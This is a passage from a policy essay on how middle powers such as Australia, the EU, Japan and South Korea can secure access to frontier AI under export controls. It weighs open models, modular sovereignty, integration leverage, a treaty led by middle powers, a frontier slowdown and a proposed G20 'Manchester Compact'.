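The Centre calls this "cooperative leverage" and thinks an ally that threatened to withhold its minerals would destroy the trust that makes them valuable. That may be right about Australia, but an ally that will never withhold anything has to rely on the United States to take its usefulness into account. The June order at first made no exception for allies. A formal exemption would be an improvement, but it might not have been enough in June, because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities and so couldn't have identified the exempt Australians.

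*To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, objects that at the most critical layers "reliance on negotiated access is a risk, not a strategy". A companion article, *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, proposes that foreign companies reserve part of their Australian data centres for the country and that Australia own a model. Reserved capacity and an open model would cost much less than the AI factories, and Australia could pursue both alongside the negotiations.

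For a country that can get reliable access, the larger gain comes from using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adapting AI this way is the best strategy in both futures where the gap is small, but in Chokepoint World the countries that did it most successfully would have the most to lose.

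### Open models and selected layers

A country that runs open models on its own chips can keep using them after a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, but Velmark's hospitals and tax office could manage with a small fraction of that. Most countries already take this approach, adapting an open model to local data instead of training their own. It protects them well until open models fall further behind the best closed ones or developers stop releasing them.

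Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", which falls between this and Leicht's project. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, compute and testing, while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and factories, where buyers care which country's law governs the supplier. Foreign AI is less established in factories than in offices, although China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

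Brookings estimates that this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing funds could supply only tens of billions. Public purchasing could make up some of the difference. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1 per cent of that to the coalition's products would give its companies €20 billion a year in reliable demand. Airbus grew partly through binding launch orders of this kind. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and nobody responsible for a product, never produced a competitor to the American companies.

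Modular sovereignty would leave the coalition exposed to a ban on chip exports. It would also be slow. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings proposes building on, plans a general model for around fiscal 2028 and a robotics model for around 2030. If AI progresses quickly, foreign suppliers may have taken over the factories by then.

### Whether integration gives leverage

Several of these strategies rely on making American AI companies need their foreign partners, and Leicht argues that they already do. AI may design a medicine or a robot, but somebody has to test the one and build the other, and European, Japanese and South Korean firms are good at that. If their industries become part of how American AI earns money, Washington will hesitate to cut them off.

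The competition economist Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, describes manufacturers handing over their data and expertise to American partners as "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". Caffarra asks who will control the combined system, expects most of the value to go to the American side, and wants Europe to build its own AI supply chain instead, from chips to models.

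A bargaining example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a German factory and an American developer each receive what they could earn alone, plus half of any extra they earn by working together.

| Situation | Joint earnings | Factory alone | Developer alone | Factory receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 100 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| After, if the developer learns the factory's methods and the factory can't switch | 140 | 10 | 60 | 45 |
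| After, if the factory keeps its data and can switch | 140 | 30 | 40 | 65 |

The developer takes the entire gain in the middle row, as Caffarra predicts, while both sides gain in the last row, as Leicht expects. The outcome depends on who holds the data and whether the factory could move to another model, so Caffarra's description fits integration without a usable alternative. Caffarra's remedy, a complete European supply, would cost at least as much as Leicht's project and would need chips that Europe can't yet make.

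### What governments have paid for

Few countries have made large commitments to sovereign AI, according to CNAS figures summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed national investment. About 70 per cent of the projects CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

| Country | Announced | Money or work so far | Still depends on |
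|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200 billion of public and private investment | Tender opened in July 2026 with up to €10 billion of public money | Imported processors |
| Japan | Noetra's models for 2028 and 2030 | Investment from 44 companies and organisations | About 27,500 Nvidia processors |
| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt campus | Reportedly $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips and export conditions |
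| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion | Planned investment | American export rules |
| Australia | Cloud for top-secret government work, due in 2027 | A$2 billion contract with Amazon | Amazon |

Comparing €10 billion with €200 billion is too harsh, because the larger figure always included private money. The tender should attract at least €20 billion from companies, for a total of €30 billion. That could pay for up to seven "gigafactories", the Commission's name for very large AI data centres. Seven gigafactories with about 100,000 processors each would have about 700,000 in total, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. The first should open around mid-2028. Brookings notes that five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

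South Korea has got more from its spending. In 2025, its developers released eight models that Epoch AI considers notable, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. They released four more in the first half of 2026. These models don't match the best American or Chinese ones, but they show that a middle power can sustain a model-building industry.

### Countries without chokepoints or capital

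Most countries can't afford any of this. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) writes that African developers choose models by affordability, access and agency. Cheap open models suit these developers, and most of them are made in China. Munga also writes that Washington is so focused on reaching the frontier before China that it is neglecting the race to spread AI.

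A few poorer countries have energy or minerals to offer. Kenya is using its geothermal energy to attract a data-centre campus, though the platforms and hardware are foreign. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and began limiting exports by quota in October 2025, but the quotas affect Chinese refineries before they affect any AI company.

Neighbours can also share the cost of an alternative. In the insurance example, a country with a GDP of $40 billion would have to spend 3 per cent of it each year to keep a $1.2 billion fallback. Ten such countries together would each pay 0.3 per cent, the same as Velmark. However, the country hosting the machines could cut off the other nine. Splitting the machines between two countries would reduce that risk at some extra cost. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments announced a $60 billion AI fund of public,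 private and charitable money, but most governments on the continent can't afford the contributions a fund of that size needs.

The United Nations offers every country a seat but controls no models or chips. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could tell small governments what frontier models can do, which they might otherwise learn only from the companies selling the models. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and computing power in developing countries. That would buy one cluster of 100,000 processors at the bottom of the price range, or employ 30,000 engineers at $20,000 a year for five years. Hiring engineers would probably do more good, because they would still have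 their skills after the chips wore out.

Richer countries could also share the benefits of AI directly, as money, free access to models or donated compute. Money is the most flexible, while access is the easiest to withdraw. The best precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Some of those countries could have built such weapons, so they had something to trade. A country with no frontier AI programme has nothing comparable to give up, so benefit-sharing would depend largely on generosity or on the producer states' competition for allies.

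### A treaty led by middle powers

The size of the membership would matter more in a binding treaty to prevent superintelligence. Under one plan, middle powers would start such a treaty without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and of its population, a threshold the European Union and India could just about meet together. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Countries that continued dangerous research would face sanctions, then full economic isolation and, in extreme cases, military action that members would justify as self-defence.

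The plan responds to the weakness of the Vassal's Wager, which leaves a country's fate to its patron. Unlike the other strategies, it also addresses the risk of losing control of AI. But until the producer states joined, members might have to give up much of the American and Chinese AI they use, and so bring on themselves part of the loss they fear from a cut-off. They would have to do this early, while the danger still looked speculative. A superpower that believed it was close to winning might accept a few years of isolation, and bombing its data centres would risk the war the treaty's supporters want to prevent.

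### China's controls and the talks with Washington

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* explains that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including released open models, and would simplify licensing for future open releases. Countries that have downloaded Chinese models can therefore keep them, but their access to the next release would be less certain, because the government can refuse even a simplified licence. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds that exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance.

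The two producer states also agreed in September on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America found no written statement that included this.

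Dependent states would gain from anything that made a war or an uncontrolled AI less likely. But two suppliers that cooperate are harder to play off against each other. If they agreed to keep their strongest models at home, or to stop open releases above some level of ability, Velmark would lose its best alternatives, possibly for good reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which still recognises the same five nuclear-armed states as it did in 1968, shows how long such an arrangement can last.

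### Pacing the frontier

A slowdown in AI development could narrow the gap between leading and dependent states. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers backed a slower pace. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses their commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but proposed legislation in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, give outside testers access and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

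A wait of two to three months is shorter than most estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier, but followers could use it to narrow the gap, particularly if the new model was already on sale. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions can't keep up with AI's progress. Slower progress at the frontier would also give Velmark's government more time to adapt.

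*AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Safety rules can have that effect when compliance costs the same for everyone. Tests that cost $100 million a year would take 0.2% of the budget of a developer that spends $50 billion, but 20% of the budget of one that spends $500 million. The charge fits the waiting period less well, since the leading company loses most by waiting, and a law that covered only frontier developers would spare small newcomers. The law would still affect a newcomer that tried to reach the frontier, such as Leicht's coalition, if it trained its models in the United States.

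The power to block training matters more to foreign customers. A government could use it to keep a dangerous model from everyone, but it could also approve a model in exchange for an informal say over who gets it. After June, that is a realistic possibility. The plan would weaken the hierarchy only if the law tied this power to published safety criteria and barred the government from using it to decide foreign access.

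An AI slowdown would have to include China, or American developers would fear losing their lead. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) reports official pushback, but finds that Chinese technology and policy circles are sceptical rather than opposed. It describes much the same reaction in the United States.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the two producer states, most large middle powers and the African Union, so dependent states would have more say than in talks between Washington and Beijing. Because G20 declarations aren't binding, an agreement would be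 easier to reach but is unlikely to be enforced.

None of the four subjects covers what happened in June. Britain could add a promise that governments will give notice before cutting off a model that foreigners already use, except in an emergency. Producer states might accept this more readily than a guarantee of supply, because they could still withdraw the model. Ninety days' notice would give Velmark's hospitals time to move to an open model if someone there still knew how to do it.
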